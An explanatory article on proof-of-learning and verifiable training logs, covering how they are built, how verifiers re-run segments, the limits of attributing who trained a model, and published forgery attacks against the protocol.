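# Proof-of-learning and verifiable training records as evidence of who trained a model

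## What a training record contains and what “who trained it” can mean

A training record is a log of how a machine-learning model got its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Someone who downloads the weights cannot tell from them which data went into the training, how much computing it took or who was behind it. Developers can publish a description, but readers then have to trust it. Even releasing the code and data with the weights does not let readers confirm the description, as Aguirre and Millet argued in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024), because repeating the training generally gives different weights.

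Since about 2020, researchers have designed training records that a second party can check. In the best-known design, proof-of-learning, the party claiming to have trained a model (the prover) keeps a log of the training, and a second party (the verifier) re-runs parts of it. Its inventors intended it for ownership disputes. Later authors want to use similar logs to check whether companies and governments follow rules on AI training. Both uses raise the question of who trained the model, which has several answers when a run uses one company's chips, another's account and a third's money.

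### Training, one step at a time

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the software takes a small group of examples, a batch, and measures how wrong the model's outputs are on it. This measure is the loss. The software then computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Finally it moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

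new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the protocol, writes this as W_i = W_{i−1} − η ∇L̂_{i−1}, where η is the learning rate and L̂ is the average loss over the batch. An epoch is one pass through all the data, so a run of E epochs with S steps each has T = E × S steps. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that step. The starting weights and the order of the data come from a pseudorandom generator. This algorithm turns a short number, the random seed, into a long sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

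A toy training run shows how the entries of a log are related. The model has a single weight w and predicts y as w × x. The three training examples are A (x = 1, y = 2), B (x = 2, y = 2) and C (x = 1, y = 4). The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is x × (wx − y). The learning rate is 0.1, each batch holds one example, and the seed gives a starting weight of 0.5 and the order B, A, C.

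| Step | Batch | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.5 | 2 × (1 − 2) = −2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | A | 0.7 | 1 × (0.7 − 2) = −1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3 | C | 0.83 | 1 × (0.83 − 4) = −3.17 | 1.147 |

Each line takes its starting weight from the line above. If A and B are swapped, the run ends at 1.111 instead of 1.147. If the learning rate is changed to 0.2, the weight is different after the first step, at 0.9. More generally, Berghoff (2020) explains in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* that once the training procedure is fixed, the starting weights and the list of examples for each step completely determine the final weights. A verifier with the log can therefore pick any line, redo the calculation and compare the result with the logged one.

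Repeating the same training steps on real hardware gives slightly different results, because drivers, software libraries and chips all affect rounding, and small differences grow over many steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that a difference between a re-run's output and the published file does not prove tampering. A verifier has to accept results that are close to the logged weights. The distance between the two is the reproduction error, and a forged record can pass if its error is within the verifier's tolerance.

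The toy run has a second weakness, unrelated to noise. If someone replaces A in step 2 with an invented example, x = 2 and y = 2.05, the gradient is still 2 × (1.4 − 2.05) = −1.3 and the weight still moves to 0.83. The altered log's arithmetic is correct, but the log misstates which data were used. Different data can produce the same weights, so a log that reproduces the weights does not prove what the model was trained on. An exact substitute may be very hard to find for a model with billions of weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers that plausible but leaves a provably secure method to future work.

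### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Cryptography can stop an author from changing a log after writing it, but a verifier cannot use it to check whether the log was true when it was written.

A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to find two files with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that file. A commitment fixes data without revealing them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says a commitment must be hiding, meaning that an outsider learns nothing about the data from it, and binding, meaning that whoever made it cannot later pass off different data as the original. A common way to make a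 commitment is to combine the data with a secret random string and publish the hash of the result.

Berghoff combines these tools in a hash tree. The prover hashes each entry of the record, hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats the grouping until one root hash remains, then signs it. Later the prover can disclose one entry and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root, and the verifier can confirm that the entry belongs to the signed record without seeing the rest.

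What a commitment proves depends on when the prover makes it. If the owner of the toy run had published a commitment to the three examples and their order before step 1, the invented example would be useless, because working it out requires the weight 0.7, which did not exist yet. A commitment made after the run fixes only what its author chose to write down. Likewise, a signature ties the file to a key but does not show who held the key or whom that person was working for.

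### What a training transcript holds

The full record of a run is its training transcript. Shavit defines it as three things: the metadata needed to repeat the run, the batches of data in order, and the checkpoints. Other authors divide the material differently, but between them they ask for much the same entries:

- the architecture of the model, the loss function, the learning rate and the other settings, with the random seed;
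- the starting weights, or the rule for drawing them, and a further record for the earlier model if the run continued from one;
- the data, usually as a list of which examples went into which batch, with hashes of the examples;
- checkpoints at regular intervals, together with the state of the optimiser (many update rules carry running averages from one step to the next, and nobody can repeat a step without them);
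- the code and the software environment;
- the type of chip, and the start and end times.

The last two items come from work on software supply chains. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of claim about a training run, covering data, code, software environment, settings, computing hardware, and times and logs. Signatures bind these claims to the hash of the finished model file, so nobody can pass them off as another file's history. The list doesn't include the name of a customer or of whoever paid.

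The newest designs log training in finer detail, but the scope of the log is no wider. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a scheme that records every update, with compact fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step. A signed chain of hashes links the entries, and a random sample of steps (1% in the main tests) is replayed. On language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts that matter for poisoning attacks. In their largest multi-chip test, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The test is demanding because they assume a malicious trainer, but "trainer" in their protocol means an untrusted program that controls the script, data, memory and storage, and the proof does not address whose program it is.

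### Four claims in one sentence

Take an invented case. Alder owns a data centre. Birch, a small software firm, opens an account with Alder and rents two thousand chips for a month. Engineers on contract to Birch write the training code and choose the settings. Cedar, a large company, sent Birch the specification and the money, and receives the weights at the end. Alder is the operator, the party that runs the chips. Birch is the tenant, the customer whose account uses them. The engineers are the developer. Cedar is the sponsor, the party that ordered, directed or paid for the run and receives the model. When a company trains its own model in its own data centre, it fills all four roles and the distinctions hardly matter. Here each of the four could state “we trained this model” without quite lying, because the sentence can carry any of these claims:

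1. Computation: these steps produced these weights.
2. Hardware: the steps ran on these chips at this time.
3. Account: this account, or the holder of this key, ordered the run.
4. Sponsorship: this party directed the run and paid for it.

Re-running the log tests only the computation claim, because correct sums in the table can be reproduced on anyone's machine. The hardware claim needs evidence from the chips, such as a statement signed with a key inside the device, and a way to connect a chip with a company. Shavit proposes a directory that lists chip owners by each chip's unique identifier. In the invented case, the directory would lead to Alder.

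To check the account claim, a verifier needs Alder's customer records. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with AI-generated images, warns that such records do not identify a person with certainty, since people share accounts and intruders take them over. The same is true of an account that orders a training run. Evidence for sponsorship consists of contracts, payments, instructions and the delivery of the weights. None of these affects a gradient, so every number in the transcript could be the same if a company other than Cedar had paid for the run.

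Lawyers who study cyber operations have already met this problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses three levels of attribution for an operation that an AI system initiates: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. A finding at one level does not entail a finding at another. The paper also cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of international law in cyberspace, for the view that an operation's origin in a government's infrastructure is usually not enough to attribute it to that state. By the same reasoning, a training run on Alder's chips is weak evidence that Alder wanted the model.

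Existing systems already separate the roles. Aguirre and Millet describe a demonstration in which a security chip on the server binds the inputs of a training job to the resulting weights. The demonstration runs on processors rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the certificate is for a machine the model's builder does not own. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits a job to a training platform, which runs it and generates the record.

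Jia and colleagues originally designed proof-of-learning for two situations. In one, an owner proves that it trained a disputed model. In the other, an owner outsources the computing to workers it does not trust, so the worker is the prover and the owner is the verifier. A valid proof from a worker is evidence that the worker did the computing, even though it does not own the model.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, informally explain ownership by comparing a model to a car. A car belongs to the person who spent money on it, and by analogy a model belongs to whoever did the computing. The comparison works when the same party pays and does the computing, but it doesn't address cases where different parties do. In the invented case, the computing was Alder's, the account Birch's and the money Cedar's. By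 the reasoning applied to the car, Cedar owns the model, even though Cedar's name appears nowhere in the log.

### Claiming a model and hiding one

An owner who wants credit for a model identifies itself and benefits from having a full record. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes proof-of-learning as a way for a developer to show that it invested the computing used to train a model that someone has stolen or released. The likely cheat is an outsider, who Jia and colleagues assume has the final weights, the architecture and the whole dataset, but not the random choices made during the run. They require that a spoof, a record that passes the check but does not describe the training that took place, take on average at least as many resources to produce as honest training: E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A], where C_T is the resources used by the true trainer and C_A is those used by the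 adversary.

A party that wants to hide its part in a run already has the secrets that keep an outsider from forging a record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a prover that trained on forbidden data and reports other data in their place, provided it expects to go undetected. Because this prover did the training, it knows the seed, the order of the data and every checkpoint. The formal definitions of both Choi and colleagues and Shavit therefore give the forger's algorithm the true record as input.

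A forger who has the true record can leave nearly all of it unchanged. Berghoff calculates how likely a verifier is to miss the false segments when it re-runs only a sample. If a log has 2,500 segments, five of them are false, and the verifier re-runs 50 at random, it misses all five about 90% of the time.

The condition on cost also stops working as a deterrent. A thief has no reason to spend as much on a forgery as the model cost to train, but Shavit points out that a party with a forbidden run to conceal might gladly pay double. For the same reason, Choi and colleagues require uniqueness, meaning that even with a great deal of time, the prover must not be able to find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. A protocol that met this standard would also settle ownership disputes, though settling them does not require a protocol this strict.

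Both papers address provers who give a false account of the training, but Cedar doesn't need one. Birch can hand over a complete and accurate transcript, with the right data, the right seed and every checkpoint, and pass the strictest test of its truth without revealing what Cedar wants to conceal, because the transcript never recorded it. This gap matters little in an ownership dispute, where the claimant appears before the arbitrator and only the computation is in doubt. It matters more when a front company answers in the sponsor's place, because the computation may then be the only thing not in dispute.

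## Proof-of-learning: making and checking a training log

The statement "we trained this model" can make four claims, and proof-of-learning supports only the one about computation. Jia and colleagues designed the protocol so that developers can train as usual and only have to save more along the way. The verifier needs only ordinary training software to re-run parts of the training, and accepts the log if the results are close to the logged weights. Despite its name, the protocol contains no mathematical proof.

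### Making the log

During training the prover fills four lists, which Jia and colleagues write as (W, I, H, A):

- W, the weights: a checkpoint every k steps, with empty entries in between (k is the checkpointing interval);
- I, the data indices: which examples went into the batch at each step;
- H, the data signatures: a hash of the examples in each batch;
- A, the auxiliary information: the learning rate and other settings at each step, the architecture, the optimiser and the loss function.

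The hashes matter most when the data are private. The prover can then publish the log without the data and show only the examples the verifier requests. Because the prover fixed the hashes earlier, it cannot publish an arbitrary series of checkpoints and later invent data to explain them.

When training ends, the prover encrypts the four lists with the verifier's public key, signs the encrypted file with its own private key, and publishes the file or just the signature, with a timestamp or in a public ledger. The prover therefore has to choose the verifier before any dispute arises. Encryption keeps rivals from reading the checkpoints, but they could still copy the whole encrypted file, sign it with another key and claim it as theirs. The timestamp settles that dispute in favour of whoever published first. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than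 You Think*, call this establishing precedence.

Precedence is the closest the protocol comes to showing who trained a model, and it works only if nobody else had the log. That is a fair assumption when the rival is an outsider, but in the invented case of Alder, Birch and Cedar, Birch's run wrote its checkpoints to Alder's machines, and the contract engineers worked with them too. Alder could copy the complete log, sign it and publish it before Birch did. The re-run would succeed because the log is genuine, and Alder would have the earlier timestamp.

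### Checking the log

The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the file and tests the starting weights. It then goes through the log one epoch at a time:

1. It measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next.
2. It picks the Q largest of these updates.
3. For each one, it checks the hashes of the data, loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the logged batches and settings.
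4. It measures how far its result, W′, lies from the later logged checkpoint, W. If the distance d(W, W′) exceeds the tolerance δ, it rejects the whole log.

The usual distance is the Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights.

The verifier tests the starting weights because a thief could otherwise take a finished model, train it for a few more steps, log those steps honestly and claim that the excellent starting weights were a lucky random draw. A prover who claims to have started from scratch must therefore name a publicly known method for drawing random weights. The verifier then checks each layer of the network with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a sample departs from a stated distribution. The test's p-value is the chance of a departure at least that large if the weights did come from that distribution. If any layer's p-value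 is below a chosen level, the verifier rejects the log.

Jia and colleagues tried the test on two residual networks, a common design for image classifiers. They trained the 20-layer ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and the 50-layer ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has as many images in 100 classes. At a significance level of 0.01, at least one layer failed after 7 steps of training on average in ResNet-20 and after a single step in ResNet-50. By then ResNet-20 had 10.5% accuracy, against 10% by chance, and ResNet-50 had 1.1%, against 1%. Since the networks failed when they were hardly better than guessing, a thief's finished model would fail too.

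A test this sensitive also rejects some honest provers. At the 0.01 level, a properly drawn layer fails 1% of the time, so a network of 20 independently drawn layers would fail about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20) unless the verifier sets a stricter level for each layer. Jia and colleagues recommend this stricter level only where the layers are not independent.

The verifier checks the largest updates on the guess that a forgery may contain a jump, since honest training usually moves the weights a little at a time. Jia and colleagues tested a forgery in which the forger trains a new network briefly from random weights, trains the stolen model for one more epoch, and joins the two logs. Both logs are valid, and the only false step is the jump between them. In the experiments, the jump was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models and far longer than any honest step, so a verifier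 that checks the single largest update in each epoch finds it. With k = 1 and 200 epochs, the verifier re-runs 200 steps. If it picked 200 steps at random, its chance of finding the jump would be only 1 in 390. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that a forger who knows Q can put Q large but genuine updates into each epoch so that the verifier checks those instead of the jump.

Selecting segments at random removes that opportunity. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) adapt the protocol for scientists who check one another's models, and propose drawing the segments with randomness that nobody knows until the prover has committed to the log. Random draws work well against forgeries that are spread through a log. If a tenth of the log was never computed, checking 29 segments finds a fabricated one at least 95% of the time, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. A verifier can still miss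 isolated false segments, as in Berghoff's calculation. With the ten draws that Nguyen and colleagues used, a verifier would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of finding a single false segment, depending on the length of the run.

### Models that start from earlier weights

Many developers train an existing model further on new data, so their starting weights fail the test for randomness. Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust for these cases. The log must come with an earlier published proof for its starting weights. If the earlier model did not start from random weights either, its proof must come with another, and so on back to a random start. The verifier records the proofs it has accepted, so it can look up an old one instead of re-running it.

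If errors are independent, the probability that an honest chain passes is the product of the probabilities that its links pass. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the re-run check wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of a small convolutional network, a common type of image model. At that rate, a chain of ten honest logs would pass only 74% of the time. Jia and colleagues expected such a limit on very long chains but had no working scheme on which to measure it. A missing link does more damage, because someone who downloads weights whose developer published no proof cannot complete the chain, even by logging every later step carefully.

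A chain can also give some information about the parties, because each prover signs its own proof. If Cedar had published a proof for an existing model and then sent the weights to Birch for further training, the chain would lead from Birch's key back to Cedar's. A sponsor that wanted to stay hidden could avoid this by having Birch start from random weights or from a third party's published model. The chain also covers only weights that pass directly from one run to the next. Jia and colleagues note that a proof cannot connect a model with a surrogate, which is a new model trained to imitate it.

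### Why a re-run never matches exactly

Computers store each weight with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics chip splits long sums among many processing units and may combine the partial results in a different order each time, so repeating a training step can produce slightly different weights. Later gradients are computed from those weights, so the difference between the two runs grows.

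Jia and colleagues divide the largest reproduction error in a log by a reference distance, d_ref. This is the distance between two models trained to completion on the same data with the same architecture, but with different starting weights and batch order. A normalised error of 1 means that the re-run ended as far from the log as an independently trained model would.

Re-running ResNet-20's training one step at a time gave a normalised error of about 0.001. Re-running all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of 0.955. Noise from the hardware and software carried the re-run almost as far from the original as a new random seed would have.

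These distances are large. Jia and colleagues put d_ref at 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50, and Fang and colleagues remeasured them as 71.5 and 58.1. ResNet-20's trained weights, treated as a single vector, have a length of about 55.5. Two vectors of that length at right angles to each other would be 78 apart, so two independently trained copies of the network have little in common as lists of numbers, even though they perform the same task.

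Software settings that force the same order of operations help only partly. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has such a mode, and with it the error for a whole ResNet-20 run fell to 0.57. The mode slowed training considerably and cost more than one percentage point of accuracy. For ResNet-50 it did not reduce the error at all. (Later work on provers with something to hide takes up exact replay again.)

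The verifier therefore needs a tolerance that satisfies

largest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

If δ is below the reproduction error, honest provers' logs fail. If it is above d_ref, the verifier would accept an unrelated model with the same architecture. δ needs to exceed the reproduction error by some margin because a single failed comparison causes the whole log to be rejected. If an honest prover has a 99.9% chance of passing each comparison and the verifier makes 200 of them, the log passes 82% of the time.

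In a summary for a wider audience, Jia and colleagues put δ at about a hundredth of the distance between independent models, which is ample for single steps but too strict for long intervals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *“Adversarial Examples” for Proof-of-Learning*, repeated the experiments with k = 100 and found normalised errors in honest logs of 0.033 for ResNet-20 and 0.333 for ResNet-50. A verifier using a tolerance of a hundredth would have rejected both logs. Accepting the ResNet-50 log would have required a tolerance of a third of the distance between independent models. A tolerance that wide makes forgery much easier, so k has to stay small for that network.

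A single tolerance δ suits a whole training run poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that honest errors are usually larger early in training than late, so a δ wide enough for the early steps is too loose for the later ones. Fang and colleagues proved that, for any required rate of accepting honest work, each step has a tightest tolerance, but they could not say how to find it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), which considers a regulator as the verifier, points out that several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance, because the distance reduces a long list of weights to one number.

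Nguyen and colleagues instead divide the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so an error of 1 means the logged result is off by that whole distance. In their tests, each verifier re-ran parts of its own honest training and set the tolerance δ at ten times the largest error it found. For the convolutional network, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a verifier would accept a logged result that differed from its own by 84% of the distance the weights moved.

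### The cost of keeping and checking a log

If training runs for E epochs of S steps each and saves a checkpoint every k steps, the log holds E × S / k checkpoints. Its size is about that number times the size of one set of weights, because the lists of indices, hashes and settings are small by comparison. The verifier re-runs Q intervals of k steps in each epoch, or E × Q × k steps in all, which is a fraction Q × k / S of the training.

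ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and at 4 bytes each a checkpoint takes 1.08 megabytes. Jia and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs of 390 steps. With Q = 1, the costs for three values of k are:

| Interval k | Checkpoints | Size of log | Steps re-run | Share of training re-run | Share of data the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 7,800 | 10% | almost all |
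| 390 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% | all |

In every row, the size of the log multiplied by the share of training the verifier re-runs is 216 megabytes, so a prover who stores a tenth as much makes the verifier re-run ten times as much.

Jia and colleagues point out that developers commonly save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so a proof with k = 390 needs no extra storage. They also found that the reproduction error for ResNet-20 at that interval stays well below 1. But each epoch then contains only one interval, so the verifier can't select a subset to check and has to repeat the entire training. The prover therefore has to store extra checkpoints if the verifier is to repeat only part of the training. Saving each weight in 2 bytes instead of 4 halves the log and adds very little error, but it doesn't change this trade-off.

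The last column comes from a formula in the same paper. If every example is equally likely to be in a re-run batch, the verifier sees, on average, a fraction 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E of the dataset. Even at one step per epoch, this is two fifths of the data. This disclosure may be a bigger obstacle than the storage for a company that treats its training data as a trade secret.

Storage also becomes a serious problem for today's largest models. Developers mostly train them with optimisers like Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that this optimiser state makes up most of a checkpoint. Jia and colleagues' formula counts only the weights, so it understates the size of a training log for these models.

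*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measured a checkpoint of 1,863 gibibytes for a model with 166.7 billion weights. That is almost exactly three 4-byte numbers, or 12 bytes, per weight, so a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take 12 terabytes. *FastPersist* (2024) uses a rule of thumb of 14 bytes per weight, which includes a 2-byte working copy and gives 14 terabytes. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) measured a similar 13.8 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A log with a thousand checkpoints would therefore need 12 to 14 petabytes. If the run made only one pass through its data, checking Q updates per epoch with Q = 1 would cover only one of the thousand intervals.

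Hash trees can reduce how much the prover has to store. Jia and colleagues considered them but decided against them, because the verifier's re-run never gives exactly the logged weights and so never gives the same hash. Nguyen and colleagues use hashes only to commit the prover to its log, and the verifier still compares weights by distance. The prover publishes one root hash for each epoch's checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, keeps those and deletes the rest. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this reduces peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but they have not yet built the ledger. They also point out a flaw in the design. If the number of draws is fixed and the prover learns the draws epoch by epoch, it knows when no draws remain and can fabricate the rest of the run.

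The formulas also leave out the computation needed to choose δ. Measuring d_ref requires training at least two models to completion. Nguyen and colleagues, whose method needs one reference run by the verifier, timed the whole process on networks with at most 500,000 weights. Re-running the ten sampled segments took between 0.3 and 1.4 seconds, while fully retraining their mid-sized models took between 6 and 25 seconds. Yet verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mostly because of the reference run, which they use both to set the tolerance and to fit a statistical test. A reference run is hardly practical for a model that took months to train. Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ at the average size of a few gradient updates, or letting the law prescribe an acceptable range. Either would take little computation, but neither shows how large the honest errors are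 for that particular model.

### The original security argument

To meet their condition on how much computation a forgery must take, Jia and colleagues had to rule out easy ways to recover the original log or make a different one that also passes verification.

The argument against recovering the original uses entropy, a measure of how many bits of information it takes to say which of many possible outcomes occurred. They add a noise term to the formula for a training step,

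W_{t+1} = W_t − η ∇L̂_t + z_t

where z_t is the noise from hardware and software. They assume that the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. Each step then adds the same amount of entropy, H(z), and a run of T steps accumulates T × H(z). Because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, the number of paths the training could take grows exponentially. With only one bit of noise per step, a run of 78,000 steps could follow 2^78,000 different paths, and nobody will find the original one by chance. The same growth is why an honest verifier has to check short intervals and cannot repeat a run from beginning to end.

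For a forger, though, any log that passes will do. One way to make one is to start from the finished weights and undo the training step by step, which means solving

W_{t−1} − η ∇L(W_{t−1}) = W_t

for the unknown earlier weights W_{t−1}. In the toy run with a single weight this is easy. The last step used example C and ended at 1.147, so w − 0.1 × (w − 4) = 1.147, which gives w = 0.83, the logged value. In a deep network the gradient depends on the unknown weights in such a complicated way that no formula for the solution is known. The forger has to guess, compute a gradient, correct the guess and try again. Each guess costs at least one gradient, which is roughly what the original step cost.

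The experiments supported this. On LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, undoing steps took about ten times as many gradient computations as training. Jia and colleagues tried to save work by taking fewer, longer steps backwards, but at learning rates above 0.0001 the errors grew quickly and the log was not valid. On ResNet-20, undoing 50 steps produced a log with a normalised error of 0.048, nearly fifty times that of honest single steps. The backward path also ended at weights that failed the test for random starting weights.

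A forger can also train forwards from a random start and steer towards the stolen weights, for instance by adding a loss term that shrinks as the model's weights get closer to the stolen ones. The verifier can rule that out by accepting only loss functions and optimisers from a known list. Jia and colleagues could not find a way to hide the steering in the training data, because the added term does not depend on the data and so gives no gradient for altering it.

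None of this is a proof. Jia and colleagues conjectured that undoing a training run by numerical root-finding always takes at least as much computation as the training, but the conjecture doesn't cover other methods. The entropy result is also limited. A huge number of possible paths makes one particular path hard to find, but some other acceptable path may still take little computation. A year later Fang and colleagues, a group that included several of the protocol's inventors, wrote that the original paper had no formal analysis of the protocol's security. They argued that a general guarantee would require solving an open problem in learning theory, which is whether someone who knows the finished weights can find a valid path to them with less computation than training takes. By then Zhang and colleagues had produced false logs that passed under some settings, without undoing any training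 steps.

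## How false proofs of learning pass the check, and what has been done about it

Undoing a training run step by step takes a lot of computation, but a forger can instead invent the checkpoints and find data to fit them. Zhang and colleagues did this under Jia and colleagues' threat model, in which the forger has the training data and may modify it. They adapted a method used to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a model gives the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues altered training images in a similar way, so that re-running training from one invented checkpoint ended within the tolerance δ of the next.

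### Training images altered to fit

In the simplest version, which Zhang and colleagues call Attack I, the forger trains a new network honestly for a while, then tries to cover the remaining distance to the stolen weights with one altered batch. The attack failed on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, where it took about as long as honest training (4,591 seconds against 4,607) and left a normalised reproduction error of 0.28, against 0.033 for an honest log. Fang and colleagues couldn't make it converge either. They wrongly wrote that Zhang and colleagues had not evaluated it, though these figures come from Zhang and colleagues' paper.

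Fang and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the number of values in an image with the number in a model update. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000, so altering one image can produce only a tiny part of the possible updates. The comparison is less decisive for a whole batch, because 128 images have 393,216 values between them. The failed attempts by two groups are probably better evidence than this comparison.

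Attacks II and III place much weaker requirements on the altered images. Each invented checkpoint is within δ of the next, so the images only have to leave the weights almost unchanged. The check assumes that a re-run ending within δ of the logged weights has reproduced a real training step, but if neighbouring checkpoints are already that close, a re-run that barely changes the weights will also pass.

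Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks with a checkpoint every 100 steps (k = 100). The table gives the lengths, in steps, at which a false log passed and took less time to make than honest training.

| Network and images | Honest run | Attack II | Attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
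| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet photographs | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

If forging time is proportional to the length of the log, Attack II produced the shortest passing log for CIFAR-10 in a quarter of the time of honest training, and Attack III in a sixth. For CIFAR-100, Attack II saved at most about a quarter of the time. Even these savings are in doubt, because Zhang and colleagues counted each round of altering the images as three gradient computations, while Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found that a round took as long as about 14. At ten rounds per step, Attack II would then be faster than honest training only for logs of fewer than about 540 steps, a limit that does not fit the timings in the table.

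A forged log can pass the check even when the forger has none of the owner's training data, so comparing their datasets for shared images may not expose the forger. Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two sets with no images in common, trained the model on one and forged a log from the other, and the forged log passed. Forging was also faster than training, even when the forger used the weakest of four graphics chips and the owner used the strongest.

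Fang and colleagues mainly object that Attack II works only if the forger may choose k. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used k = 100 and a δ of 0.1, a tenth of the distance between independently trained models. When Fang and colleagues reduced both by a factor of ten, the attack no longer converged. Training software adds small constants for numerical stability, which keep the gradient from reaching zero. Fang and colleagues argue that the verifier should set k and can prevent the attack by setting it low.

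Fang and colleagues are right that the prover should not choose the interval k, but a low k requires more storage. A verifier of very large models may therefore have to accept long intervals, and nobody has tested the attack in that setting. Fang and colleagues also object that a forger should not know δ, although their own threat model lets the forger know both δ and Q, the number of updates the verifier checks per epoch.

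### A loose tolerance and a predictable selection

Fang and colleagues then showed that a forger can pass the check without altered images by making every step in the log tiny. The logged update and the update the verifier recomputes are both far smaller than δ, so the difference between them is too, and the log passes whatever data it lists. Reducing δ doesn't solve this, because the forger can always log smaller steps, while honest provers cannot reduce the noise of their hardware.

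They tested this on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 against the strictest verifier, one that re-runs every update. With δ at 0.008, the error stayed well below the limit throughout. The forgery involves no training and, for each checkpoint interval, needs at most as much computation as one forward pass (running the model on a batch without computing gradients). A real training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so the forgery needs at most a third as much computation as training when k = 1, and at most a three-hundredth when k = 100. It was more than 40 times as fast as Zhang and colleagues' attacks and worked at any k.

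The other weakness is the rule for choosing which updates to re-run. Fang and colleagues carried out the forgery that Jia and colleagues had foreseen, placing five large but genuine updates in each epoch for a verifier with Q = 5. In every epoch the verifier picked those five and none of the invented ones. Only 5 of the 390 steps in each epoch involved any training. With k = 1, their formula gives an average of 1.04 forward passes per logged step, about a third of the computation needed for training. The attack fails if the verifier checks more updates than the forger expected, or picks them at random after the prover has committed to the log.

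### Three assumptions without proofs

Behind these failures Fang and colleagues identify three assumptions, which they call reproducibility, representativeness and cheapness.

Reproducibility means that anyone who repeats an honest step with the logged data and settings will get close to the logged result:

‖W_{t+1} − Ŵ_{t+1}‖ ≤ δ for every step t

Here Ŵ_{t+1} is the verifier's result. Fang and colleagues proved that there is a tightest tolerance that still accepts a required share of honest steps, and a loosest tolerance that keeps false acceptances below a chosen rate. If the second is smaller than the first, no tolerance can meet both requirements. Nobody can yet calculate either limit, because the noise depends on the chips and software, and there is no precise model of how it behaves during training.

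A set of updates is representative if it contains an invalid update whenever the log does, so the verifier can judge the whole log by checking only that set. To find such a set, the verifier would have to know which updates were necessary for reaching the final model, or which could not have occurred if an earlier one had been wrong. Researchers who study optimisers have worked on similar questions without settling them. The largest-updates rule does not address the problem, because it selects updates by size alone and ignores how they depend on one another. Checking randomly chosen updates avoids the need for a representative set, but it gives only a probability of finding an invalid update.

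Cheapness concerns a different kind of forgery, in which every step is genuine training but the forger used the stolen weights to find the path. The assumption is that this never costs less on average than honest training:

E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)]

F is any procedure that turns the dataset D and the finished weights W_T into a valid log, P is an honest log, and C measures the resources needed to produce a log. Whether the assumption holds depends on the shape of the loss. For some simple models the loss has a single lowest point, which everyone who finishes training reaches. The loss of a deep network has many low points, with many paths to each. Nobody knows whether someone who already has the weights at one of those points can find a valid path to it with fewer resources than honest training takes. Fang and colleagues compare such a procedure to transferring everything one network has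 learned to another, whereas most existing transfer methods preserve only how a model behaves on its task.

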